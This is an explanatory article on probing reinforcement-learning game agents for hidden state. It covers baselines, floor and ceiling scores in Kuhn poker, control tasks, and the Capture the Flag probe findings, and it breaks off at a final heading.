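# Probing deep reinforcement-learning agents for representations of opponents and hidden game state

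## What does it mean to probe a game-playing agent for hidden information?

Probing is a way to find out what information a trained neural network carries in its internal numbers, called *activations*. A researcher records the activations while the network runs, then trains a small classifier, the *probe*, to predict some fact from them. For a game-playing agent, the facts of interest are often part of the *hidden game state*, meaning facts the agent cannot observe at that moment, such as where an opponent stands, what cards it holds, or what it is about to do.

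In the version of Capture the Flag used in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), two teams in a maze try to steal each other's flags, and each agent receives only the pixels of its own first-person view. If an agent is chasing an opponent who turns a corner, the opponent disappears from those pixels, though the game engine still has its exact coordinates. A person in the same chase would keep a rough idea of where the opponent had gone. A probe can test whether the agent's activations still carry the opponent's position, even though the agent has no component built for tracking opponents and was not explicitly trained to predict where they are.

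### An agent with no component for beliefs

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action; from time to time a reward arrives, and the learning rule makes the actions that led to it more likely. A *model-free* agent learns this way with a network that maps observations straight to actions and value estimates. It has no built-in simulator of the game and no module that computes beliefs. Usually the network has two outputs: a policy, which is a probability for each available action, and a value, which is a forecast of the reward still to come. Some agents fold the two together into Q-values, one forecast per action, and pick the action with the highest. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard update:

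Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and reaching state s′, the agent moves its old forecast a fraction α of the way towards the reward plus its best forecast from s′, with the latter discounted slightly by γ. The rule uses only transitions that have occurred, not the probabilities that govern the game or the opponent.

Agents of this sort can be very strong. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of about 15 million parameters to play a strategy game on a grid, where each player sees only its own cells and their immediate neighbours. The only reward was +1 for winning and −1 for losing. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Throughout training it played against itself, which is called *self-play* (in other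 versions, the agent also plays earlier copies of itself). Self-play matters for probing because an agent that has met only its own style of play has had no reason to learn what other styles reveal about hidden information.

Generals.io and Capture the Flag are both *partially observable*, meaning that an agent's current observation does not determine the state of the game. Many enemy positions are compatible with the same view of the board, and a network that uses only the current view cannot distinguish them. A recurrent network narrows the possibilities by using memory. Its activations at one step feed into the next, so that z_t = u(z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), where z_t is the current activations, a_{t−1} the last action and o_t the new observation. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) reported that adding this kind of memory to a Q-network improved its estimate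 of the underlying state. Straka and colleagues supply memory through the input, which includes the location of the enemy base once the agent has seen it and the opponent's army and land totals over the last 512 steps. A probe that recovered the base's location from that network might therefore have found only a copy of an input.

### The posterior

An ideal player would use its memory to maintain the *posterior*, meaning the probabilities of the hidden facts given everything it has observed and how the other players behave. Suppose the fleeing opponent was equally likely to have gone left or right. The agent watches the left exit, where an opponent that went left would have appeared by now with probability 0.8, and sees no one. The odds are now 1 to 0.2 in favour of right, so the probability of right has risen from 0.5 to 0.83. But if opponents in that spot go left twice as often as right,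 the probability of right is only 0.71 after the same observation. The posterior therefore depends on the opponent's habits as well as on the agent's observations.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give the general rule. After action a and observation o, the probability of each possible state s′ becomes

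p_new(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) · p_old(s)

Here T is the probability of moving from s to s′, and O is the probability of the observation in s′. T depends on the opponent's policy. As He and colleagues show, an opponent with a fixed policy can be treated formally as part of the environment by averaging the transition probabilities over the opponent's possible actions, weighting each action by how often the opponent takes it.

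Training a network only for reward can lead it to encode information about the posterior over possible states, because expected reward is an average over that posterior. Jaderberg and colleagues write the value as the sum, over possible states, of each state's probability given the history times the return expected from that state. Lambrechts and colleagues build on the known result that the best achievable reward from any history depends on that history only through the posterior. So a network that forecasts reward well has to keep the information in the posterior that its forecasts depend on, but not necessarily the rest. For example, if guarding the right exit is the better move whenever the probability of "right" exceeds one half, the policy doesn't need to distinguish 0.71 from 0.83, though an accurate value estimate does.

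Lambrechts and colleagues tested the idea on problems where they could compute or approximate the posterior. In one, a sign at the start of a 50-step corridor shows which way the treasure lies at the far end. They measured how many bits of information the agent's recurrent memory shared with the posterior during training. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits out of a possible 6.67, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return. When the researchers added randomly drifting variables that didn't affect the reward, information about these fell during training while information about the relevant state rose. This is good evidence that training on reward alone can make memory carry more information about the posterior. But the problems contained no opponent, and in the basic corridor the correct posterior puts all its weight on a single state, so remembering is enough (the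 pattern also held when the agent's moves sometimes went astray). The researchers also used a neural network to measure the shared information, and it could detect information in a form that a simple probe would miss.

Other designers build an explicit model of the hidden information into the agent. Stratego, a board wargame in which each player conceals the types of its pieces, has been played at a high level by agents with and without such a model. DeepNash, the agent in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), learned by model-free self-play and used no search. Ataraxos, which Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, adds a separate belief network trained on self-play games, where the true piece types are on record. During play, this network generates plausible arrangements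 of the enemy's pieces, and a search procedure tries moves against them. One can learn what Ataraxos computes about the hidden pieces by reading the belief network's output. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) makes the general point that the location of an explicit model is known because the designers chose it.

The design of He and colleagues falls between the two. It has a dedicated opponent network but can train it through the Q-values alone, without labels for the opponent's strategy. The designers thus choose where the agent should represent its opponent but not what that representation contains, whereas in an ordinary model-free agent they specify neither.

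### How a linear probe works

Jaderberg and colleagues' procedure is a good template. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?", and asked each at five time offsets from past to future, which made 200 facts. As the trained agent played, they stored its recurrent state at every step and recorded the true answer to each question from the game engine. The agent never received these answers. They collected data from 4.5 million game situations.

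From this point the agent's network is frozen; nothing the probe learns can change it. For each question the researcher fits a logistic regression,

p(h=1 | z) = sigmoid(w·z + b),

where h is the hidden fact (1 for yes, 0 for no), z is the list of activations, w holds one weight per activation and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing w and b so that the probe gives high probability to the true answers, that is, minimising the sum of −log p over the yes cases and −log(1 − p) over the no cases. The probe is deliberately weak. It can add up evidence that the network has already laid out, but it has little capacity to work out an opponent's position by itself.

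The logistic form also suits the question because Bayes' rule is additive in the logarithm of the odds, so each new observation adds a term. In the corridor example, the odds of five to one have a logarithm of 1.61, and sigmoid(1.61) is 0.83, the posterior. If a network accumulated log-odds along some direction in its activations, a logistic probe could therefore read the posterior from that direction. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a purely linear memory can accumulate log-odds without error when the hidden state changes deterministically. They constructed the filter rather than training it, so their proof shows that such a code is possible but not whether training finds it.

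A probe must be tested on games that were not used to train it. Capture the Flag agents act 15 times a second, so neighbouring moments are nearly identical, and splitting moments at random would put near-copies of the training data into the test set. Jaderberg and colleagues instead split the data by whole games. They trained the probe on two thirds of the games and tested it on the remaining third, and did this three times.

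The score may be plain accuracy, but accuracy misleads when one answer is rare. If an opponent is in the base 5% of the time, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time without detecting anything. Researchers therefore often report *AUC*, the probability that the probe ranks a random yes case above a random no case. A perfect ranking scores 1 and chance scores 0.5, as does the probe that always answers "no". Jaderberg and colleagues also balanced the regression by giving yes and no cases equal total weight. The output is then a probability for a world in which both answers are equally common, so it can't be compared directly with the posterior for the actual game. A high AUC shows that the activations order the cases well, but not that the agent has the odds right.

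For a quantity such as the total of an opponent's cards, the probe uses linear regression instead of logistic regression and is usually scored by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Probes sometimes fail to recover the quantity. *SkyNet* (2026), which studied a planning agent in a card game, found no positive R² when probing the baseline's activations for the sum of the opponent's face-down cards. Only a variant trained with extra prediction heads scored above zero, reaching 0.168.

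Linear probes are commonly used to study what a network has learned, but Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that interpretability work of any kind was still scarce in multi-agent settings. Probe scores should be compared with baselines, because a probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to inference by the agent.

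### Three ways for a fact to be hidden

An opponent's *position or status* is hidden when the agent can't sense it. In *Pursuit-Evasion for Car-like Robots with Sensor Constraints* (2024), when the opponent drops out of view, its coordinates in the observation become zeros and a visibility flag flips. The agent has often observed the opponent a moment earlier, so remembering that observation and allowing for movement since then helps a lot. *Strategic Communication under Threat* (2025) uses an explicit module for this, which takes the opponent's last observed state and the time elapsed and returns an estimated position with an uncertainty.

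*Intent*, in these studies, means a goal or event that another player will bring about later. An agent could not observe it even with a full view of the game, because it has not happened yet. Researchers get the label by looking ahead in the recording, so it reflects what the player did rather than what it planned. For example, an opponent that set out for the base but was tagged on the way counts as a "no". If the other player chooses at random, the outcome may not yet be determined when the probe tries to predict it.

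*Private information*, such as a hand of cards or the type of a Stratego piece, is already fixed but hidden by the rules. If the agent has never observed it, the agent cannot remember it and has to infer it from counting, the rules, and the other player's actions. Seeing this information can make a large difference. In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026), a search program for a card game won about 26% of its games against an expert program when it had to re-deal the hidden cards at random, and 85% when it could see them. Inference could not close that whole gap, because play rarely reveals a hand completely.

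### Behaviour and transfer

Researchers can also test for hidden information through behaviour, by setting a task that the agent can solve only if it has the information. *Towards mental time travel* (2021) used a task in which three objects pop up, each out of its own box, and sink back. The lids close, the agent turns away, and then it must go to the box with a particular object. An agent with a hierarchical memory mastered the task with delays of 30 seconds after each object, while a transformer baseline stayed near chance. Success shows that the information influenced the agent's actions. Decoding alone cannot show this, because a probe may read out information that the policy ignores. Failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have kept the information without learning to act on it. In that case, a probe can find information that the behavioural test misses.

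Transfer tests measure how well a trained agent performs a task it did not train on. Jaderberg and colleagues tested their Capture the Flag agents on "fetch", the same game without opponents, in which two teammates collect flags. Their full agent averaged 37 flags a match, compared with 9 for an agent trained by self-play and 44 for an agent of the same design trained on fetch itself. The full agent had therefore learned something general about mazes and teammates. But a transfer score depends on everything the agent has learned, so it rarely isolates the agent's knowledge of one hidden fact. This test also provides no evidence about whether the agent represents opponents, because fetch has none.

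## When does a high decoding score show that the agent has inferred something?

Everything that a network's activations carry about a particular game came in through the agent's *history*, meaning its observations and its own past actions. Lambrechts and colleagues accordingly write the recurrent state as a function of the history and nothing else. The weights do hold general knowledge about how opponents behave, but they stay the same from one game to the next, so they can't distinguish one hidden hand from another. The data-processing inequality of information theory turns this into a bound:

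I(z; h) ≤ I(history; h)

Here z stands for the activations, h for the hidden fact, and I for *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can lose information about an opponent but cannot create it.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this inequality to BERT, a language model. They argued that BERT almost certainly gives every sentence distinct activations, so one could in principle recover the sentence from them. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would measure how much sentences reveal about grammar and would teach us nothing about BERT. Similarly, if a game-playing agent's memory never merges two histories, a perfect probe on it would measure how much the play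 reveals about the opponent's cards, regardless of what the agent had inferred from it.

A raw decoding score is hard to interpret without two reference scores. The *public-information floor* is the score achievable from the rules and counting alone, without interpreting anyone's behaviour. The *Bayes ceiling* is the best score any decoder could reach from the agent's history, which is the score of the exact posterior. A probe that only matches the floor provides no evidence that the activations reflect the opponent's behaviour. A probe that reliably beats the ceiling points to a mistake in the experiment, such as including a hidden card in the observation.

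### Floor and ceiling in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is small enough to work out both by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card, and the third card stays unseen. Player 1 can check or bet one chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 can fold or call, and after a call the higher card wins.

Suppose player 2 holds the queen and player 1 bets. Based only on which cards remain, player 1 is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. That is 1 bit of uncertainty, and guessing either card is right half the time, so the floor for decoding accuracy is 50%.

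To find the ceiling we need player 1's habits. At equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, player 1 bets a jack with probability α, never bets a queen, and bets a king with probability 3α. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) lists these strategies for every α from 0 to 1/3, and *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) gives the same ratio of three to one. As long as α is above zero, so that player 1 does sometimes bet,

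P(king | bet) = (½ · 3α) / (½ · 3α + ½ · α) = ¾

The remaining uncertainty is −(¾ log₂ ¾ + ¼ log₂ ¼) = 0.811 bits. The bet therefore provides 0.189 bits of information, and no probe on any network can recover more. The best possible accuracy is 75%, which player 2 gets by guessing "king" every time.

A probe's *cross-entropy* is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true card. The exact posterior scores 0.811 bits. A probe that scores 0.85 has reduced the starting uncertainty of 1 bit by 0.15 bits, or about 79% of the 0.189 bits available. A probe that puts 64% on the king every time would score about 0.85. It would be right 75% of the time, the same as the exact posterior, so accuracy would not distinguish the two. As Pimentel and colleagues show, subtracting the cross-entropy from the starting uncertainty gives only a lower bound on the information in the activations. The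 remaining 21% may be absent from the network, or the probe may have failed to extract it.

The ceiling also depends on who is betting. The table keeps the queen in player 2's hand and changes only player 1's habits.

| Player 1's habits | P(king) after a bet | Bits the bet reveals | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets jacks and kings equally often | 1/2 | 0 | 50% |
| Plays the equilibrium | 3/4 | 0.189 | 75% |
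| Bets kings and never bluffs | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A probe accuracy of 75% is therefore the highest achievable against the equilibrium player, but only halfway between the floor and the ceiling against the player who never bluffs. This matters for agents trained by self-play, because their opponents change during training. If the probe's score rises over training, the agent may have got better at reading its opponents, or the opponents may have become easier to read.

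The choice of hands also affects the best possible accuracy. If player 2 holds the jack or the king, a bet reveals player 1's card, because player 1 never bets the queen at equilibrium. Over all hands with an opening bet, the best possible accuracy is 87.5%, while the floor stays at 50%.

The highest possible AUC depends on which hands the researcher pools. Every hand in which player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet looks the same to player 2, so even the exact posterior can't rank one above another, and the AUC ceiling is 0.5. If we add the hands in which player 1 checks, and set α to 1/3, the ceiling rises to 0.83, because player 1 always bets with the king and usually checks with the jack. An AUC of 0.6 would therefore be impossibly high for the first set of hands but could be poor for the larger set.

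Larger games have too many possible hidden states to enumerate. A rummy opponent's opening hand could be any of billions of combinations, and weighing them requires the probability that the opponent would have acted as it did with each one. Lambrechts and colleagues approximated the posterior with a set of sampled states in the problems where they could not calculate it exactly. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) review covering the main criticisms of probing in language research, describes another option. One can train a dedicated model to predict the hidden fact from the full input instead of the frozen activations. Belinkov calls this upper comparison a skyline. It falls below the true ceiling by an unknown margin, so a probe that matches it may still miss much of what could be inferred from the input.

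### What the probe learns from its labels

Kuhn poker also illustrates why scoring above the floor doesn't prove that the agent has inferred something. Whether player 1 has bet is one of player 2's inputs. A probe trained on that input alone, with the true cards as labels, will learn that three bets in four come from a king. It reaches the ceiling with no poker agent involved. A network that only copied the bet into its activations would produce the same score. In both cases the inference happens when the probe is fitted, because the probe learns the opponent's habits from the labels.

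The probe's score on the agent's activations should be compared with the score of the same linear probe trained on the raw observation. If the two do equally well, the information was already linearly decodable from the observation, and the high score is not evidence that the agent inferred anything. If the probe on the activations does better, the network has made the information easier to decode. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) made this claim in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* about agents that must spread out over three landmarks. They accepted that the observation already contained everything relevant, and argued only that the first hidden layer represented the other agents' destinations more explicitly. Their agents had no memory, so the current observation was the right baseline. For an agent with memory, the baseline probe needs the whole history of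 observations, or at least a long stretch of it. Otherwise, an agent that has only remembered where it last saw someone will appear to have made an inference.

A non-linear probe on the raw observation is also worth running as a skyline, an estimate of how much a general-purpose learner can extract from the same inputs and labels. If a linear probe on the activations beats it, the agent has worked out something that the learner could not find in its data. *Excess Separability* (2026) sets a similar requirement for detecting whether a language model has seen test questions in training. Researchers must compare their probe with the strongest classifier they can build from surface differences between the seen and unseen questions.

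Little computation can still be enough to beat a linear probe on the raw input. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. An observation O takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and a hidden fact is true with probability 0.73 when O is −1 or 1, and 0.5 when O is 0. The output of a linear probe on O can only rise or fall as O increases, so the best such probe ignores O and gives a constant answer. Adding O² as a second feature improves the probe by 0.0257 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), even though O² is computed from O and contains no new information. The gap persists even with unlimited data.

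A network can produce something like O² without having learned anything, because random weights followed by a non-linear function also transform and combine the inputs. A recurrent network's state will also depend on earlier observations, even without training. Researchers therefore probe an untrained network of the same design for comparison. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did so with ELMo, a language model. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer, and with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained network on top of the same word representations, so almost all of ELMo's score didn't depend on training on context. Hewitt and Liang also describe how giving the probe less training data can make the comparison more revealing. Zhang and Bowman had found that trained and untrained networks scored nearly the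 same when the probe had plenty of training data, but that the trained ones scored much higher when it had little. For a game-playing agent, the untrained network should process the games that the trained agent played. If it plays its own games, it will play them badly, and the two probes will be tested on different situations with different maximum achievable scores.

### Constant guesses and the stage of the game

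In Kuhn poker, always guessing "king" reaches the 75% ceiling, so any report of accuracy should also give the score of the best constant guess. In Matiisen and colleagues' experiments, a constant guess scored well because the agents developed favourite landmarks.

Base rates can also shift over the course of a game. If an opponent is rarely in the agent's base early on but often there near the end, a probe that reads only the clock will get an AUC above 0.5 on moments pooled from whole games. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies networks that process sequences, handles this by comparing its control probes with a baseline that depends on the position in the sequence. In a card game, the baseline should likewise use all the information that is public at that point. Mohan (2026), in *IRumAI*, uses a baseline of this kind for rummy, based on card counting.

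### The agent's own plan

Suppose three agents will each end up at a different one of three landmarks. If one agent has settled on landmark 1, the other two must end up at landmarks 2 and 3, so knowing the first agent's plan raises the chance of guessing either one's destination from 1/3 to 1/2 without any observation of them. An agent's activations have to encode its own plan, since they produce its actions, and Matiisen and colleagues found that an agent's own destination was generally easier to decode than the other agents' destinations. So part of what looks like a representation of another agent's intent may come from the agent's representation of its own intent.

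In competitive games, the agent's plan can also cause the event that the probe is predicting. If the label is "the opponent returns to its base in the next few seconds", a probe could succeed by detecting the agent's plan to attack that base, because an attack makes the opponent more likely to return to defend it. The agent's plan can't affect which private cards the opponent was dealt, because the deal comes first. The agent's own hand rules out some hands for the opponent, but a properly computed floor already includes that.

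A researcher can control for the agent's plan by grouping moments according to what the agent went on to do and scoring the probe within each group. Another way is to train one probe on the plan alone and a second on the plan and the activations, then check whether the second predicts better. Matiisen and colleagues also ran a probe on the network's output, but this is a weaker check because the acceleration an agent chooses at one moment may reveal little about where it intends to finish.

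Comparing a baseline with "baseline plus activations" can fail badly, as Liang and colleagues found with image classifiers. They asked whether adding certain internal signals to a classifier's stated confidence helps predict when the classifier is right. They then replaced the true labels with artificial ones generated from the confidence alone, so that the internal signals could add nothing. A small non-linear probe still showed a gain in 308 of 600 tests, while a linear probe showed none.

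The researchers traced the false gains to how the software chose which version of each probe to keep during training. It kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out data, but the researchers scored the probes on their probabilities. The baseline probe tended to reach its best accuracy early, before its probabilities were well fitted, so it scored worse than it could have. In one set of 120 tests, choosing the version with the best probabilities from the same training runs reduced the false gains from 50 to none. Replacing the internal signals with random noise had produced false gains just as readily (80 of 120, with a second implementation of the probe).

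The correction makes the comparison less sensitive. When Liang and colleagues planted a real signal of about 0.005 nats, the corrected comparison missed it in all 20 trials in each of two settings. A permutation test did better, detecting the signal in 11 of 20 trials in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other. This test reassigns the internal signals among examples, favouring reassignments that are plausible given the classifier's outputs, and refits the probe each time to see how large a gain arises by chance. The planted signal was tiny, about a twenty-sixth of what a bet reveals in Kuhn poker, so the insensitivity may matter less for games in which behaviour reveals a lot. An equivalent test for a game-playing agent would shuffle activations only among moments at which the agent had the same plan.

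### Splitting the data by game

Splitting the data by whole games matters even more for private cards than for positions, because the opponent's cards barely change during a game. If moments from one game fall on both sides of the split, a probe can memorise which opponent's cards go with a distinctive feature of that game, such as the agent's own hand. Mohan split the rummy data by game for this reason. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) similarly keeps all sentences built from one template on the same side of the split.

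One can test for leaks by pairing each game with the hidden facts of another game and retraining the probe. *Refit the Probe* does this with its sequences, shuffling whole runs of labels so that each run keeps its internal pattern but is paired with the wrong sequence. Its control probes stayed within 0.003 of the baseline on all three tasks, while the real probes reached accuracies between 0.94 and 1. A high control score would have meant that the labels could be predicted from something other than the sequence itself.

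Splitting by game also reduces the effective sample size. Ten thousand moments from fifty games contain only about fifty independent deals, so error bars that treat every moment as a separate case will be far too narrow.

### How much the probe can do by itself

Hewitt and Liang's main concern was that a powerful probe might learn the task instead of revealing what the network has learned. To measure this they invented *control tasks*. For parts of speech, they gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. No rule of grammar connects words to these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

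selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on randomly assigned labels, a difference, or selectivity, of 26 points. A non-linear probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it was barely better on the real task and could learn almost any set of labels. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its score on random labels to 80.6% and left its real score at 97.2%. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity. Control tasks, which use random labels like these, are still a standard recommendation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the answer to the worry that high accuracy reflects the probe's capacity.

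Control tasks don't carry over to games automatically. Belinkov observes that they suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. They need inputs that recur, as words do. In a pursuit game, a researcher could randomly assign a yes or no to each cell of the map, then train the probe to predict the answer for the cell where the agent last saw its opponent. High accuracy would show that the probe can memorise a table of positions. Shuffling labels between whole games detects leaks but not this kind of memorisation, because nothing the probe memorises would help it predict the labels of a new game.

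Pimentel and colleagues reject the reasoning behind selectivity. They argue that if the aim is to find out how much information the activations contain, researchers should use the best probe they can train, because a better probe gives a tighter estimate. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since much of knowing a language is remembering words. They propose comparing the activations with a simplified version of the same activations. When they compared BERT with word vectors that ignore context, BERT's activations gave more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and at most 12% more about grammatical relations between words. According to Belinkov, later work found that this criterion and control tasks are almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

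For game-playing agents, we want to know whether the agent has turned its history into something its later layers can use. I(z; h) alone can't be the target, because a network that simply stored its history would maximise it. Pimentel and colleagues call this aim ease of extraction and suggest that probing research should focus on it, though they note that nobody had defined it well. In many agents, a single linear step separates the last shared layer from the action scores, so a linear probe is well justified at that layer because it can extract roughly the same information as the policy could.

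*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points to another weakness of selectivity. Its own probing method scored 74.48% on the random part-of-speech task, which made it appear the least selective of the methods compared, although a separate test suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't encode random labels. If the activations make each word easy to identify, even random tags are easy to decode, and the high control score reflects the network as well as the probe.

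Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with an estimate of how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is longer when the probe needs a complex rule or many examples. This measure separates real tasks from control tasks better than accuracy does, though Belinkov notes that it still depends on the choice of probe and data. A game study could more simply report a linear probe and a small non-linear probe side by side, on both the activations and the raw history.

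None of these controls can establish that the agent uses the information. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained language models on data in which a property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still decode that property from the models. Testing whether an agent uses the information requires a causal intervention, in which the researcher changes the activations and observes the agent's behaviour.

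### Low scores

A low score is even harder to interpret than a high one. *Excess Separability* calls it weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that a linear probe could not read the property from the layer tested. The information may be present in a non-linear form or in another layer. The SkyNet probes may have failed to recover the sum of an opponent's face-down cards for either of these reasons, or because play in that game reveals little about the sum.

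A probe can also miss a real signal because the sample is too small. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* points out that control tasks check only positive findings, and proposes calculating the smallest effect that a given probe and dataset could detect. In a game, researchers can test this directly by adding an artificial signal of known strength to the activations, as Liang and colleagues did with their classifiers. If the probe misses an artificial signal as large as the gap between floor and ceiling, its failure to find the real one is not evidence that the real one is absent.

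### A checklist for reading a probe result

1. Which opponents and which moments went into the score, and where do the floor and the ceiling lie for exactly those?
2. Does the probe beat the best constant guess, and a guess based on the stage of the game?
3. Does it beat linear and non-linear probes that receive the same history directly?
4. Does it beat the same probe on an untrained network that processes the same games?
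5. If the label is another player's intent, does the result hold among moments when the agent's own plan was the same?
6. Did the researchers keep whole games together when they split the data?
7. How well does the same probe learn random labels, and did the researchers select it by the score they report?
8. If the score is low, could the test have detected an effect of the size that the game allows?

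## What did probes find in the Capture the Flag agents?

The probes on DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents recovered a good deal of information about flags, bases and teammates. It is much less clear whether the agents had to infer any of it, because several of these facts were visible on their screens or could be worked out from their rewards. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues described the agents and the probing in a 2018 preprint and published the work in *Science* in 2019 as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*.

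Many of the probed facts concern flags, so understanding them requires knowing the rules. Two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map. To score, a player must touch the flag in the opposing base, carry it home and touch their own team's flag, which must be at its base. Players can tag opponents, which sends them back to their own base after a delay. If the tagged player was carrying a flag, the flag drops and becomes *stray*. If a player touches their own team's stray flag, it returns to its base. A player from the other team can pick it up and continue carrying it home.

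### The agents

Each agent receives a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels 15 times a second and picks one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. A convolutional network, which detects local patterns wherever they occur, condenses the image into a list of numbers. A fast recurrent network takes in this list at every step, along with the agent's last action and reward. A slow recurrent network updates once every 5 to 20 steps, using the fast network's state, and feeds its output back to the fast network. The two recurrent networks also share an external memory that they can write to and read from.

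The probes read the agent's two recurrent states, which affect its actions only indirectly. The fast network's state sets the mean and spread of a random vector, the agent samples this vector, and further non-linear layers turn the sample into an action and a value estimate. The probes could therefore pick up information that never reaches the policy. They could also miss information stored in the external memory.

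Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 of these agents together, for about 450,000 games each, drawing teammates and opponents of similar strength from the same population. In their self-play baseline, agents rewarded only for winning did not learn. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own internal rewards for 13 game events, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent. Weaker agents periodically copied the network and rewards of stronger ones, with small random changes, so the rewards in the population gradually became better at producing wins. On average, a team of two trained agents captured 16 more flags per game than a team of two humans.

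### What the probes recovered

The 200 probes described earlier (40 yes-or-no questions at five time offsets) used 4.5 million situations, equivalent to every step of 1,000 games from one player's point of view. That is enough data for all but the rarest events. Jaderberg and colleagues probed the fully trained agent, earlier versions of it, and an untrained network of the same design. They also probed a baseline agent trained by self-play, with the standard points of Quake III Arena, the underlying video game, as its reward.

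The paper's main text gives scores for one feature, "both flags are stray", with an AUC of 91% for the trained agent and 70% for the baseline. It presents this as an example of how the trained agent's activations represented facts about the past particularly well. A supplementary figure plots the scores for all the features, including those of the untrained network. Its averages cover all 40 questions at each time offset, so they mix facts about opponents with facts about teammates and the agent itself.

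A probe could score 70% on this feature by detecting only whether the agent's own team is carrying the opposing flag, since both flags cannot be stray while someone is carrying one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the team is carrying it in 40% of the moments when the flags are not both stray. The probe would correctly rank those moments below every moment with two stray flags and guess on the other 60%, giving an AUC of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. A similar shortcut is possible for any feature that excludes something easy to detect. The 91% score is harder to reach this way, though a probe that also detected when opponents were carrying a flag would get closer to it.

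The 21-point gap is hard to attribute to any one cause because the trained agent differed from the baseline in its recurrent networks, external memory, training partners and rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues trained intermediate versions, including one without the slow network, but the figure compares only the full agent, the baseline and the untrained network. It is also unclear whether the probes for the two agents were trained and tested on the same games. If each agent played its own games, flags may also have gone astray in different situations.

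In probes on earlier versions of the agent, information about its own base became decodable first, then information about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later information about tagging and the teammate's situation. The agents' internal rewards shifted in a similar order. Early in training, the reward for picking up the opposing flag was large. Later it shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent's capture both doubled. This fits the finding of Lambrechts and colleagues that memory comes to hold what reward depends on. However, play also changed during training, so some facts may have become easier to decode because the games were more orderly.

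### Neurons for flags

Jaderberg and colleagues also looked for single neurons that encoded one fact. They recorded 100 games against a scripted opponent of medium skill and, for each fact, searched for the neuron and threshold that best separated steps where the fact was true from steps where it was false. They called a neuron distinctly selective if this rule was right on more than 97% of the 450,000 steps. The trained agent had four such neurons and the self-play baseline had two. One was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. *Capture the Flag*, a blog post about the work (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), also describes a neuron that activates when an opponent has taken the agent's flag.

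A rule with one neuron and one threshold can overfit very little, so this test is stricter than a regression on the whole recurrent state. But a rule that always predicted "no" would also pass if the teammate held the flag only 2% of the time. The activation plots are better evidence because they show that the selective neurons take clearly different values in different situations.

After about 45,000 games, information about the teammate was spread over many neurons, and by about 200,000 games a single neuron encoded it. A linear probe can read both forms, so a decoding score alone would not have revealed the change. A single neuron is convenient for a causal intervention, since a researcher could switch it off and watch what the agent does, but the preprint includes no such experiment.

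Moments with the same flag status, room type and respawn status formed clusters in a two-dimensional map of the activations made with t-SNE, a method that places similar activation patterns close together. The baseline's clusters were less coherent. Clusters show which differences dominate the activations, but not that the network computed those differences, since two moments in the same coloured room also look alike in the pixels.

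### Facts the agents could read off

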